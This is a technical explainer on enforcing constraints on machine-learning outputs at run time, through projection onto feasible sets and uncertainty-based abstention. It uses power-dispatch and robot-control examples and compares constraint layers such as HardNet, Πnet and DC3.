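# Projection and uncertainty gating: enforcing constraints on the outputs of machine-learning models at run time

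## What projection and uncertainty gating are

Projection and uncertainty gating control the output of a machine-learning model at run time, while the trained model is in use. Projection replaces an output that breaks a stated requirement with the nearest output that meets it. An uncertainty gate withholds an output when the model's estimated uncertainty is too high and passes the case to something else, often a person or a simpler program. Otherwise, it lets the output through unchanged. Engineers use both methods where a wrong output can do harm, for instance in power grids, robots and medical diagnosis.

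A machine-learning model can return an answer that breaks the constraints of its problem. For example, every five minutes, grid operators in the United States solve a problem called economic dispatch, deciding how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest total cost. Exact solvers exist, but some studies need tens of thousands of solutions, so researchers train neural networks to imitate the solvers. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) uses dispatch as its running example. Two of the requirements are that production must equal demand and that no generator may exceed its limit. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts, the first of two generators can produce at most 60, and a trained network assigns them 70 and 40. Total production is then 10 megawatts above demand, and the first generator is 10 megawatts over its limit.

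### Why training does not rule this out

Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs are close, on average, to the solver's answers on a set of solved examples. But an output close to a permitted one may still be forbidden. Nothing in the network's arithmetic forces two outputs to add up to a given input, so their sum will almost always be at least slightly off. The network can also violate the limits, because the cheapest plan tends to run the cheap generator at full output. This puts the correct answer exactly on the limit, so any overestimate exceeds it. Min and Azizan (2024) note in *HardNet* that networks in general can closely approximate a function that obeys a constraint and still violate the constraint, especially where the function only just meets it.

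The usual remedy is a penalty. During training, the quantity to minimize becomes

‖y − ŷ‖ + λ |a(ŷ)| + ν max(0, −b(ŷ)),

where ŷ is the network's output and y the solver's answer. The term a(ŷ) should be zero (production minus demand), b(ŷ) should not be negative (a generator's limit minus its production), and λ and ν set the price of each violation. A requirement that enters only in this way is a soft constraint. A hard constraint is one that the system enforces on every output.

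The penalty makes a network much more likely to return a permitted output, but does not guarantee one. Zhu, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees*, measured its effect on two simulated local grids with solar installations, using 1,000 test cases drawn from the same range of conditions as the training cases. On the larger grid, which has 129 nodes, a network trained without the penalty returned a permitted output in 8.81% of cases, and the penalty raised that to 69.37%. On the 33-node grid, the penalty raised the share from 47.70% to 87.20%. Correcting the outputs at run time brought it to 100% on both grids.

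Van Hentenryck judges penalties more harshly, saying that a network trained with them breaks some constraint on almost every new instance. The difference is probably due to equality constraints. The network of Zhu and colleagues outputs only the settings of the solar units, and a separate calculation derives the voltages and currents from the equations of the grid, so those equations hold automatically and only limits can be violated. In a test by Min and Azizan, however, the network itself had to satisfy 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. Trained with penalties, it met all the inequalities but violated every equality, by about 0.1 on average.

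The penalty may not help at all far from the training data. Min and Azizan also trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2. The mean violation was 0.60 without a penalty and 0.69 with one. The penalty is computed only on the training examples, so it can't correct the network's output when a new input arrives.

### The path of one output

Some vocabulary first. The raw output is what the model returns before any correction. The feasible set is the set of all outputs that meet the stated constraints for a given input. For the two generators it contains every pair (p₁, p₂) that adds up to the demand, with each number between zero and its generator's limit, and it changes whenever the demand changes. Projection returns the point z of the feasible set C(x) that lies closest to the raw output ŷ:

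P(ŷ) = argmin ‖z − ŷ‖ over all z in C(x).

A raw output that is already feasible is its own nearest point, so it passes unchanged. To save time, some methods return a feasible point that may not be the nearest. Van Hentenryck describes one for dispatch that moves every generator's output the same fraction of the way towards its upper or lower limit, so that total production matches demand. Zhu and colleagues move the raw output in a straight line towards a known feasible point and stop once it is inside the feasible set. They also call this projection, though strictly it is a different repair.

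A gate compares a score s(x), which measures how uncertain the model is about the input x, with a threshold τ. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) defines the system as returning the model's output if s(x) ≤ τ and otherwise returning ⊥, a symbol for "no output". Returning ⊥ is called abstention. When the gate abstains, a fallback takes over, which may be a human expert, a stronger model, a further round of tests or, for a machine, a safe stop. Lowering τ makes the gate stricter. This reduces coverage, the share of inputs on which the gate releases an output, and is meant to reduce selective risk, the error rate among the released outputs.

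Put together, one output takes this path:

1. The model receives an input and returns a raw output.
2. A check tests the raw output against the constraints, or compares the uncertainty score with the threshold, or does both.
3. If the raw output lies outside the feasible set, projection moves it inside. If the score is too high, the gate withholds it.
4. A released output becomes an action, such as a setting sent to a generator. The fallback acts if the gate has withheld the output, or if no feasible output exists (demand may exceed what all the generators together can produce).

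Many systems have only some of these pieces, and the order varies. In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) built a dispatch system that has nearly all of them. They built it because earlier analyses had found networks whose plans cost less than 1% above the optimum on average but more than 100% above it in the worst case. In their system, one network predicts a plan, and a repair step makes it feasible. A second network produces a lower bound on the cost of any feasible plan, so the plan can exceed the optimal cost by at most the difference between its own cost and that bound. If the difference is within a tolerance set by the user, the system releases the plan. Otherwise, a classical solver computes an optimal one. On a large model of the European transmission grid, with a tolerance of 2%, the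 system ran over 1,000 times faster than a classical solver alone. The check resembles an uncertainty gate, but it compares the threshold with a proven bound rather than an estimate of uncertainty.

Formal verification instead tries to prove, before deployment, that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in some range. Exact methods could not do this for networks of practical size when Min and Azizan reviewed them. Projection and gating need no such proof because they handle each output as the model produces it, but they require extra computation on every input and a fallback that is ready to use.

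### Requirements that a formula can and cannot settle

Projection works only if someone can write the requirement as a formula over the output and evaluate that formula when the output arrives. For example, it can enforce the requirement that outputs sum to demand, but not the requirement that a diagnosis is correct. If a model labels tumours benign or malignant, both labels are permitted outputs, so projection has nothing to correct even when the model chooses the wrong one.

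In a sense, one can write down a test for correctness. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a perfect gate that would compute the distance between the model's prediction f(x) and the true answer f*(x), and reject the prediction whenever that distance exceeded a tolerance. But f*(x) is not available at run time, so a real gate instead uses a score that should be high when the error is large. A common choice is based on the probability that the model assigns to its most likely label, with a lower probability meaning higher uncertainty.

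An uncertainty score is a proxy for error, and a good one has to catch errors with different causes. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) separates rejection for ambiguity, where the classes overlap or the training labels contained mistakes, from rejection for novelty, where the input is rare or conditions have shifted since training. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that more data of the same kind will not remove the overlap, since the available features may not determine the answer. The probability a model assigns to its top label is easy to compute, but Rabanser notes that it tends to be too high on ambiguous and unrecognizable inputs, which are the ones a gate most needs to stop. An uncertainty score can mislead in both directions, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer or unsure of a correct one.

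A gate would be an equally poor substitute for projection. A network can be entirely confident of a split that misses the demand, and there is no reason to estimate from a score what can be checked by addition. Some requirements fall in between. "Within 2% of the cheapest plan" resembles a case for a gate because it depends on an unknown, the cost of the cheapest plan. Klamkin and colleagues could still check this requirement without guessing, because the theory of linear optimization provides a computable bound on that cost.

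### A constraint on the output is not yet a requirement on the world

In the dispatch example, projection makes the generator settings add up to the demand figure the network received, but it doesn't guarantee that supply will match consumption. The demand figure may be a forecast that turns out to be wrong, and a generator may not deliver the power it was set to produce.

The gap is wider for moving machines, because there the requirement does not mention the output at all. A robot's controller outputs a command, such as a speed and a turning rate. The requirement is that the robot must not hit an obstacle, which concerns its position, some time later. Someone has to translate one into the other, and Min and Azizan do it with a standard tool of control theory, the control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state x (where it is and which way it faces) that is negative in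 every unsafe state. They require that h never fall faster than a fixed multiple of its current value:

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x), with α > 0.

If h starts at or above zero, the inequality keeps it there. The rate dh/dt depends on the state, the equations of motion and the command u, which enters those equations linearly in the systems considered. The inequality is therefore a linear constraint on the output u at each instant, and a correction step can enforce it.

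The robot's behavior depends on more than the correction. The sensors have to measure x accurately, and the equations of motion have to describe the actual robot. The inequality also applies at every instant, while a computer issues commands in steps. The mathematical constraint can also be stricter than the real requirement. In Min and Azizan's simulation with two elliptical obstacles, the controller trained with a penalty appeared to avoid both obstacles but still violated the constraint, which requires a wider margin than avoiding a collision does.

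Gating has the same gap. Rabanser gives the example of a car in dense fog, where high uncertainty should lead it to slow down or stop. The gate can withhold an output immediately, but the car needs time and distance to stop.

### Where the two ideas come from

Projection and uncertainty gating are both older than modern machine learning. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues trace gating, whose older name is the reject option, to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow, who worked out when a recognition system should decline to answer, given penalties for errors and refusals. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived a general relation between the probability of error and the probability of rejection, and showed that the error probability follows directly from the rejection probability as the threshold varies. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, interest revived as applications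 of machine learning multiplied.

Projection comes from numerical mathematics. Censor, Chen and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Projection Methods for Convex Feasibility Problems*, date its first use to the 1930s, when mathematicians solved systems of linear equations by projecting a trial point onto the solutions of one equation after another. Others later extended the method to inequalities. It entered optimization in 1964, when Goldstein proposed taking a step that reduces the function being minimized and then projecting the result back onto the permitted set. Levitin and Polyak independently arrived at the same method a year later. Bertsekas (1976), in *On the Goldstein-Levitin-Polyak Gradient Projection Method*, noted that projection is difficult for a general set of linear inequalities, because each projection requires solving a quadratic program, which is itself an optimization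 problem. If each variable has only an upper and a lower bound, projection just clips each number to its range.

Attempts to solve optimization problems with neural networks go back to the 1980s. In *OptNet*, Amos and Kolter (2017) instead made the solution of a quadratic program the output of a network layer, and worked out how that solution changes with the layer's inputs so that ordinary training could pass through it. Projection onto linear constraints is a quadratic program, so a layer of this kind can serve as a constraint layer, a final layer that returns only feasible outputs. The constraints can also be learned. In one experiment, the network learned to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles from examples alone, without the rules. HardNet and the dispatch systems use constraints that an engineer has written down before training begins.

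## What moving an output to the nearest permitted point guarantees

Projection returns a feasible output whenever one exists. If the feasible set is also convex and contains the correct answer, projection never moves the output further from that answer. Both conditions can fail in practice, and the set can exclude the correct answer without anyone noticing.

Here y is the raw output, y* the correct answer and C the feasible set for the current input. The projection P(y) is the point z in C closest to y in straight-line distance ‖z − y‖, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate differences.

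### One constraint, then two

For a single linear constraint a·z ≤ b, where a·z means a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …, projection has a simple formula. The boundary of the constraint is flat, and the shortest path to a flat surface is perpendicular to it, which here means along a. Subtracting t times a from y lowers a·y by t‖a‖². The excess to remove is a·y − b, so t must be (a·y − b)/‖a‖². If there is no excess, the output stays where it is. One expression covers both cases:

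P(y) = y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖².

In Min and Azizan's example, the first of two numbers must be at least as large as the second, so a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. The raw output (3, 5) has an excess of 2, and ‖a‖² is also 2, so the formula subtracts a once and returns (4, 4). For an equality a·z = b, the formula omits the maximum, so it moves the output whether a·z is above or below b.

With several constraints, applying the formula to each in turn may not give the nearest feasible point, or even a feasible one. In the two-generator example, suppose demand is 100 megawatts, the first generator is limited to 60, and the second generator's limit is too high to matter. The network returns (75, 45), which totals 120. Balancing takes 10 from each generator and gives (65, 35). The first generator is still over its limit, and clipping it gives (60, 35), which is 5 short of demand. Clipping first gives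 (60, 45), and balancing then gives (57.5, 42.5). This plan is feasible, but it is 17.7 from the raw output, while the nearest feasible plan, (60, 40), is 15.8 away.

Finding (60, 40) requires treating both constraints together. With two generators, a sketch is enough, because the feasible plans form a line segment from (0, 100) to (60, 40), and (60, 40) is the point on it closest to the raw output. Larger problems usually need an iterative solver. If the solver stops after a fixed number of steps, as in *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025), the result only approximates the projection and may still break an inequality slightly.

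### Why the error cannot grow

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear constraints always produce a convex set. Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning*, prove that if a convex set is closed (it includes its boundary) and not empty, it has exactly one point nearest to y. There can't be two, because if p and q tied, their midpoint would also be in C and would be closer to y than either of them, just as the midpoint of an isosceles triangle's base is closer to the apex than its ends are.

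The next step concerns an angle. Let p be the nearest point and u any other point of C. A short step from p towards u stays inside C, so it cannot lead closer to y. The angle at p between the direction to y and the direction to u must therefore be at least 90 degrees:

(y − p)·(u − p) ≤ 0.

If the correct answer y* lies in C, it can play the part of u. The triangle with corners y, p and y* then has a right or obtuse angle at p, which makes the side from y to y* the longest. Expanding the square of that side gives the error inequality, which the monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014) derives in the same way:

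‖P(y) − y*‖² ≤ ‖y − y*‖² − ‖y − P(y)‖².

The squared error falls by at least the square of the distance moved. Suppose the correct plan in the example is (55, 45). The raw output (75, 45) has an error of 20, and the projected plan (60, 40) has an error of 7.1. The squared error falls from 400 to 50, a drop of 350, which is more than the 250 that the inequality guarantees.

How much the error itself falls depends on the shape of the set. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (Hay and Sharon, 2026) gives bounds on the reduction for a ball of radius δ. If the raw output lies a distance Δ outside the ball and the true value lies in it, projection reduces the error by at least Δ√(Δ/(δ + Δ)) and at most Δ. With a radius of 3 and a raw output 1 unit outside, the reduction is between 0.5 and 1. Enforcing a loose constraint that the raw output barely violates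 may therefore improve accuracy very little.

The guarantee covers the output as a whole, so individual numbers in it can still get worse. In the example, the network had the second generator exactly right at 45, and projection moved it to 40. The largest single error can grow too. Suppose three generators are off by +3, −3 and −3 megawatts, leaving the total 3 short. Balancing adds 1 to each, and the errors become +4, −2 and −2. The sum of squares falls from 27 to 24, but the largest error rises from 3 to 4. For an output of n numbers, Min and Azizan prove that projection can raise the largest error by a factor of at most √n.

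The inequality also does not apply to a repair that returns a feasible point other than the nearest one. Min and Azizan's fast layer for linear constraints moves each violated constraint to its limit and leaves the value of every satisfied one unchanged. Given the raw output (50, 60) and a demand of 100, it keeps the first generator at 50, because 50 is within the limit, and returns (50, 50). Projection would return (45, 55). If the correct plan is (42, 58), projection cuts the error from 8.2 to 4.2, while the fast repair raises it to 11.3. Min and Azizan prove that their repair multiplies the error by at most a constant, which depends on the constraints and is about 6.2 for these two. This bound is enough for their main theorem, that a network with this layer can still approximate any permitted function, because a small enough raw error stays small after multiplication by a constant.

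Convexity has another useful consequence. For any two raw outputs y and y′,

‖P(y) − P(y′)‖ ≤ ‖y − y′‖.

The proof uses the angle inequality twice, once at P(y) with u = P(y′) and once at P(y′) with u = P(y). Adding the two gives ‖P(y) − P(y′)‖² ≤ (P(y) − P(y′))·(y − y′), and the right-hand side is at most the product of the lengths of the two vectors. So projection onto a fixed feasible set does not amplify noise in the raw output. When demand changes, the set moves, and the released plan can move even if the raw output does not.

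### Sets with gaps and curves

Many power stations cannot run below some minimum level. Suppose a generator must be either off or producing between 20 and 60 megawatts. The permitted values are 0 and everything from 20 to 60, which is not a convex set because of the gap. Projection sends a raw output of 9.9 to 0 and a raw output of 10.1 to 20, so a difference of 0.2 becomes 20. At exactly 10 there are two nearest points, and the software has to pick one. Because the set is not convex, projection can also increase the error. If the correct value is 20, the raw output 9.9 is off by 10.1, and its projection is off by 20.

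The error can at most double. Since y* is in C, the nearest point P(y) is at least as close to y as y* is. Going from P(y) to y* by way of y therefore gives

‖P(y) − y*‖ ≤ ‖P(y) − y‖ + ‖y − y*‖ ≤ 2‖y − y*‖.

This argument does not require convexity. *A Quadratically Convergent Alternating Projection Method for Nonconvex Sets* (2025) proves more generally that if the raw output changes by r, its nearest point moves by at most twice the distance from y to C plus twice the length of r. The first term does not shrink with r, so the bound still allows the jump. The textbook *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains that projection onto a convex set brings a point closer to every member of the set, while projection onto a non-convex set may bring it closer to some members and take it farther from others.

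Curved equations raise the same difficulty, because a straight line between two points on a curve generally leaves the curve. *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation* (Nespoli, Biswas and Medici, 2025) derives an exact condition for when projection helps forecasts that must obey such an equation. The condition amounts to the truth being closer to P(y) than to y. This holds wherever on the curve the truth lies if the curve bends away from the raw output, but may not hold if the curve bends towards it.

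Ordinary forecasts tend to fall on the side of the curve where projection carries no guarantee. In Nespoli and colleagues' example, the second quantity is the square of the first, and a forecaster predicts each by its average. The average of the squares is never less than the square of the average, so the forecast falls on that side, inside the bowl of the parabola. As an extreme case, suppose the first quantity is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The second is then always 1, and the forecast is (0, 1), which has an error of 1 in both cases. The two nearest points on the parabola are roughly (0.71, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5). Whichever point is chosen, the error falls to 0.58 if the true value is on the same side and rises to 1.78 if it is on the other, so the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.75. Projection is worth doing here only if a forecast that breaks the equation is useless. Nespoli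 and colleagues suggest estimating in advance whether projection will help, by sampling plausible true values on the curve and counting how many are closer to the projected forecast P(y) than to the original forecast y.

### When the correct answer is outside the set

The error inequality is guaranteed only if y* lies in C, which nobody can check at run time because y* is unknown. Suppose true demand is 110 megawatts but the meter reads 100. The correct plan is (60, 50). The network, which also receives the weather and the time of day, returns (62, 50), an error of 2. With a correct meter, projection would return exactly (60, 50). With the faulty meter, it removes 12 megawatts to match the reading and returns (56, 44). The error rises from 2 to 7.2, and the grid is 10 megawatts short, whereas the raw output would have been 2 megawatts over.

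For a convex set, the damage has a limit. Projection does not increase distances, so P(y) is no farther from P(y*) than y is from y*, and therefore

‖P(y) − y*‖ ≤ ‖y − y*‖ + (distance from y* to C).

In the example, the faulty set lies 7.1 from the correct plan, so the error after projection could not have exceeded 9.1. A slightly wrong constraint adds little error, but even if the network's output is exactly correct, projection moves it away from the correct plan by the full distance to the faulty set.

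Hay and Sharon use a ball around a trusted rough estimate as the permitted set, with a radius meant to bound that estimate's error. They point out that too large a radius only makes the correction more conservative, but too small a radius may exclude the true value and void the guarantee. Engineers therefore have a reason to leave some slack in any constraint that rests on a measurement or an estimate. But when the constraint is there for safety, the slack may admit dangerous outputs.

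Leaving out a constraint also enlarges the permitted set. If the first generator is now at 30 megawatts and can rise by only 15 in five minutes, the plant cannot carry out the plan (60, 40), even though it meets both constraints in the program. The error inequality still holds, but meeting the program's constraints no longer guarantees that the plant can carry out the plan. Even when the list of constraints is complete and accurate, a wrong but permitted output passes unchanged, as a wrong tumour label does. If the network returns (10, 90) when the correct plan is (60, 40), the error stays at 70.7.

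### Nearest in which units?

The nearest point depends on how one measures distance, so a change of units can change the result even when the generators stay the same. Suppose the raw output is (50, 60) and the demand is 100. With both generators in megawatts, projection takes 5 from each and returns (45, 55). If a programmer records the second generator in kilowatts instead, a change of one megawatt there counts as 1,000 units. Projection then takes nearly all of the correction from the first generator and returns about (40, 60) in megawatts.

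Weights can be chosen deliberately so that the least trusted numbers move most. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) gives an example with forecasts of 1.5 and 5.6 for two products and 8.7 for their total, which do not add up. Minimizing ordinary distance spreads the gap evenly and gives 2.03, 6.13 and 8.17. Weights based on the typical size of past forecast errors, which in this example are largest for the total, give 1.72, 6.09 and 7.80. A third method, which uses absolute differences and allows only whole numbers, gives 2, 6 and 8. All three results add up, apart from rounding, and choosing among them is a judgment about which forecast should change most.

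The guarantees carry over to weighted distances. *Asymptotics of constrained M-estimation under convexity* (2025) proves that, for any such distance, the nearest point in a convex set is unique and projection does not increase distances measured with the same weights. The error can increase when it is measured with different weights. In the kilowatt example, if the correct plan is (46, 54), projection reduces the error very slightly in the mixed units but raises it from 7.2 to 8.5 in megawatts. The designer should therefore choose weights that reflect the errors that matter in use, rather than let the data's original units set them.

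### Empty sets and absurd outputs

If no output meets all the constraints, there is nothing to project onto. With generator limits of 60 and 100, a demand of 170 leaves the feasible set empty. The plan (60, 100) comes closest to meeting demand, but the definition of projection does not determine which customers lose power.

Zhang and Mo's program divides the airtime of a shared wireless channel among sensors so that no sensor's latest reading gets older than its deadline. In every time slot, it projects a proposed division onto the set of divisions that meet all the deadlines. In simulations with four sensors, it missed no deadline in ten runs, while four other scheduling methods missed deadlines in 1.65% to 64% of slots. Their guarantee assumes that the set is never empty. But the set depends on how old the readings already are, and therefore on the program's earlier choices, so a division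 permitted now can leave none permitted later. Zhang and Mo propose that the program then flag the problem and choose the division that minimizes the largest overrun, but their guarantee does not cover this emergency mode.

The software can report an empty set, but projection may hide a badly wrong raw output. *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a point from outside the set always lands on its boundary, and that a great many points can land on the same spot. With a demand of 100, projection returns (60, 40) for every raw output whose first number exceeds its second by 20 or more. That includes (75, 45), which is a modest error, and (5000, −3000), which suggests a broken sensor or a corrupted network. The plan (60, 40) also looks normal, since correct plans often lie on a limit too. An operator who receives only the projected plan can't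 tell these cases apart.

The distance the output moved does distinguish the two cases, since it is 15.8 in the first and about 5,800 in the second. If the correct answer is in C, the raw output's error must be at least this large, because no feasible point is closer to y than P(y). A system that discards the raw output after correcting it loses this warning.

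## Computing the projection inside a neural network

A formula gives the nearest feasible point for a single linear constraint. Several constraints together usually have no such formula, so a program must either search for the nearest point numerically or use another feasible point. A constraint layer does this for every output, so it has to be fast. Many designers also keep the layer in place during training. Training follows the gradient, the rate at which the loss (the quantity to minimize) changes with each parameter, so the program must also be able to compute how a small change in the raw output affects the corrected one.

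### One formula for several linear constraints

Min and Azizan avoid the search. The version of HardNet for linear constraints, HardNet-Aff, takes constraints of the form b_l ≤ Ay ≤ b_u. Each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one constraint, and A and both limits may change with the input. An equality is a row whose two limits coincide. The layer returns

P(y) = y + A⁺ [max(0, b_l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − b_u)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

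The square bracket contains the correction that each constraint needs, which is zero if the constraint already holds. A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, converts these corrections into changes to the outputs. Because AA⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying P(y) by A shows that each violated constraint now equals its limit and the others keep their values.

In the generator example, with a demand of 100 megawatts and a limit of 60 on the first generator, the rows of A are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose the network returns (66, 50), which is 16 over the demand and 6 over the limit. The formula corrects both violations exactly, which requires taking 6 from the first generator and 10 from the second, so the layer returns (60, 40). The nearest feasible plan is (58, 42), which takes 8 from each generator. That plan meets the demand and brings the first generator under its limit, but the formula misses it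 because it lowers the first generator only to the limit.

The difference here is small (11.7 megawatts moved instead of 11.3), but it grows when two constraints are nearly parallel. If a fuel budget, p₁ + 1.1p₂ ≤ 120, replaces the generator limit and the network returns (50, 51), the plan is 1 megawatt over the demand and well within the budget. The formula lowers the total by 1 megawatt while keeping fuel use unchanged, so it cuts the first generator's output by 11 and raises the second's by 10. The result is (39, 61), although the much closer plan (49.5, 50.5) also satisfies both constraints.

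The formula works only if, for every input, some feasible output exists and A has full row rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. A therefore cannot have more rows than outputs. Economic dispatch with three generators breaks this rule because it has four rows, one for the demand and one for each generator's limits, but only three outputs. Where the formula does not apply, Min and Azizan compute the nearest point with a numerical solver such as OptNet.

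A layer that always returns 0 would keep outputs below 1, but it would also make the network useless. Min and Azizan's approximation theorem shows that their layer avoids this problem. The theorem assumes that the inputs come from a closed and bounded region, that A varies continuously with the input, and that some type of network without the layer can approximate every function in a given class arbitrarily closely. Networks of that type with the layer attached can then approximate every function in the class that satisfies the constraints.

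The proof compares the raw output y with a permitted answer y*. Since y* violates nothing, y can break the constraints only by as much as Ay differs from Ay*. The violations are therefore at most ‖A‖‖y − y*‖ in size, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Multiplying by A⁺ stretches them by at most ‖A⁺‖. Counting upper and lower limits separately gives

‖P(y) − y*‖ ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖) ‖y − y*‖.

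Continuity keeps the factor in brackets below some finite number for all inputs, though it can be large. In the fuel budget example, it is about 85. For projection to the nearest point of a convex set, the error inequality gives the same theorem with a factor of 1. In both cases the theorem shows only that a good network exists, and training may fail to find it.

### Searching for the nearest point

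Πnet, which Grontas and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, does search for the nearest point. It splits the constraints between two sets that are each easy to project onto. One is an affine set, the flat set of points that satisfy the equalities, and projecting onto it takes a matrix multiplication. The other is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each number, and projecting onto it takes clipping. A limit on a combination of outputs, such as the fuel budget, does not fit in a box directly, so the method introduces an extra variable w and adds w = p₁ + 1.1p₂ to the affine set and w ≤ 120 to the box.

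A procedure called the Douglas–Rachford algorithm combines the two projections. It keeps a working point s and repeats three steps:

1. Project s onto the affine set and call the result z.
2. Compute (2z − s + 2σy)/(1 + 2σ), clip it to the box and call the result t. For the extra variables, clip 2z − s instead.
3. Replace s with s + ω(t − z).

The raw output is y, and the designer chooses σ > 0 and ω between 0 and 2. The point 2z − s is the mirror image of s in the affine set. Step 2 averages this point with y, and repeating the step makes the loop converge to the feasible point nearest y instead of any other feasible point. Once t and z are equal, the point lies in both sets and the loop has finished.

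In the earlier example, the raw output is (75, 45) and the nearest feasible plan is (60, 40). With σ = ½, ω = 1 and s starting at the raw output, the first pass gives z = (65, 35), and the next two give (62.5, 37.5) and (61.25, 38.75). The total is exactly 100 after each pass because z always lies in the affine set. The first generator's excess over its limit halves with each pass, from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25 megawatts, and is about 0.01 megawatts after ten passes. For the raw output (66, 50), on which HardNet missed the nearest plan, the first pass gives that plan, (58, 42).

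A computer has to stop after a finite number of passes and return z. The equalities then hold exactly, apart from rounding, but the inequalities hold only approximately. Grontas and colleagues describe the outputs as "feasible-by-design", which for an inequality means feasible to within a tolerance. If a limit must never be exceeded, an engineer can enter a slightly lower one, such as 59.9 instead of 60, so that a result slightly over 59.9 is still under 60.

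The number of passes needed to reach a given tolerance depends on the constraints and how they are scaled. With linear constraints, each further decimal place takes a roughly fixed number of additional passes, whereas for convex sets in general, ten times the precision can take ten times as many passes. On a problem with 1,000 variables, Grontas and colleagues first rescaled the rows and columns of the constraint matrix to similar sizes. Their tuning procedure then set the number of passes at 50 instead of 350, and the time for 1,024 problems fell from 1.89 to 0.28 seconds.

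Training needs the gradient through this loop. One could store every pass and differentiate them one by one, but that takes a lot of memory. Πnet uses the implicit function theorem instead. Write one pass as s ← Φ(s, y). When the loop has settled, another pass changes nothing, so s = Φ(s, y). If y changes slightly, s must change in a way that keeps this equation true. Differentiating both sides gives

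(I − ∂Φ/∂s) · ds/dy = ∂Φ/∂y,

a linear system for the unknown response ds/dy that involves only the final point. Grontas and colleagues solve it approximately, by default in at most 25 steps that each cost about as much as one pass of the loop. The answer is inexact because the loop has not fully settled and because the matrix on the left may have no inverse. When they compared it with the change measured by nudging the raw output, the discrepancy shrank rapidly as they allowed more steps.

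### Starting from a point that is known to be safe

A program that already has a point strictly inside the feasible set can find a feasible output without a search, by drawing a line from that point to the raw output and stopping where the line leaves the set. *RAYEN* (2023) builds a layer on this idea, which is similar to the repair that Zhu and colleagues use for solar installations. Suppose two generators have limits of 60 and 80 megawatts, with no demand to meet, and the interior point is (30, 20). If the raw output is (75, 40), the line reaches the first generator's limit two thirds of the way along, at (60, 33.3). The nearest feasible point is (60, 40), so this method cuts the second generator's output by 6.7 megawatts even though it was within its limit.

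The method works for any combination of linear constraints and several curved convex ones, including quadratic constraints and second-order cones (limits on the length of a vector). For each type of constraint, it needs only a formula for where a line crosses the boundary. When used to approximate optimization problems, the layer was 20 to 7,468 times faster than the solvers in *RAYEN*'s comparison. But the feasible set must be the same for every input, and finding the interior point takes a lot of computation beforehand. In dispatch, demand changes every five minutes, and the interior point would have to change with it.

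A design presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 uses a second network to compute a new safe output for each input. That network's training borrows from decision rules, which are simple formulas from input to output that one can prove feasible over a range of inputs. For generators with limits of 60 and 100 megawatts, one such rule assigns 40% of demand to the first and 60% to the second, which meets the demand and both limits up to a demand of 150 megawatts. The design releases a mixture of the safe output and the ordinary network's output, with just enough weight on the safe one to satisfy the limits. At a demand of 100 megawatts, the safe output is (40, 60). If the ordinary network returns (75, 25), a weight of 3/7 on the safe output gives (60, 40).

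Weaknesses in the safe network affect the mixture. In the example, the safe network's rule breaks the first limit when demand exceeds 150, so the proof no longer applies. A safe plan that lies on a limit also causes problems, because if the ordinary network violates that limit even slightly, the mixture has to put all its weight on the safe plan. The ordinary network's output must also meet the equalities before the mixing starts, since mixing a balanced plan with an unbalanced one gives an unbalanced plan.

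### Solving for some outputs and correcting the rest

*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) handles equality constraints by having the network return only some of the outputs and computing the others from the equations, a step called completion. If demand is 100, the network returns p₁ and the program sets p₂ = 100 − p₁. A correction step then reduces any inequality violations by gradient descent, and the program recomputes p₂ to keep the total at 100.

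Suppose the network returns p₁ = 75, which is 15 megawatts over the limit of 60. The squared violation is 225, and its slope with respect to p₁ is 30. With a step size of 0.1, the first correction lowers p₁ by 3, to 72. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining excess, so after ten steps the plan is still 1.6 megawatts over. A step size of 0.5 would reach 60 in one step, and a step size of 1 would overshoot to 45, which is permitted but needlessly far from the network's output. With many constraints, no single step size suits all of them. Donti and colleagues can guarantee convergence only when the constraints are linear.

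Completion can also fail. Min and Azizan give the example of two outputs that must satisfy x·y₁ + (x − 1)·y₂ = 1, where x is the input. At x = 0 the equation does not depend on y₁, and at x = 1 it does not depend on y₂, so completion cannot solve for the same output at every input.

In exchange, DC3 can handle curved constraints. Donti and colleagues tested it on AC power flow, a version of the dispatch problem that includes the physics of alternating current, for a grid with 57 nodes. On 97 of 100 test cases, its plans cost on average 0.22% more than a classical solver's. On the other three, its plans slightly broke the constraints, which let them cost up to 5.5% less than the optimum.

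### The methods on the same problems

Min and Azizan tested HardNet on the small one-dimensional problem used for the earlier violation figures, where the training points cover only the middle of the input range. Each part of the range had its own limit on the output. HardNet broke none of these limits and had a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a plain network, 2.36 for one trained with a penalty, and 1.15 for DC3.

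This large gain in accuracy comes from information in the constraints. For inputs above 1, for example, outputs had to stay below a line at most 0.5 above the true function, so moving an overestimate down to the line brings it close to the right answer. When Min and Azizan spread the training points over the whole range, the advantage disappeared. HardNet's error was 0.06 and the plain network's was 0.04, though the plain network still broke the limits by 0.02 on average.

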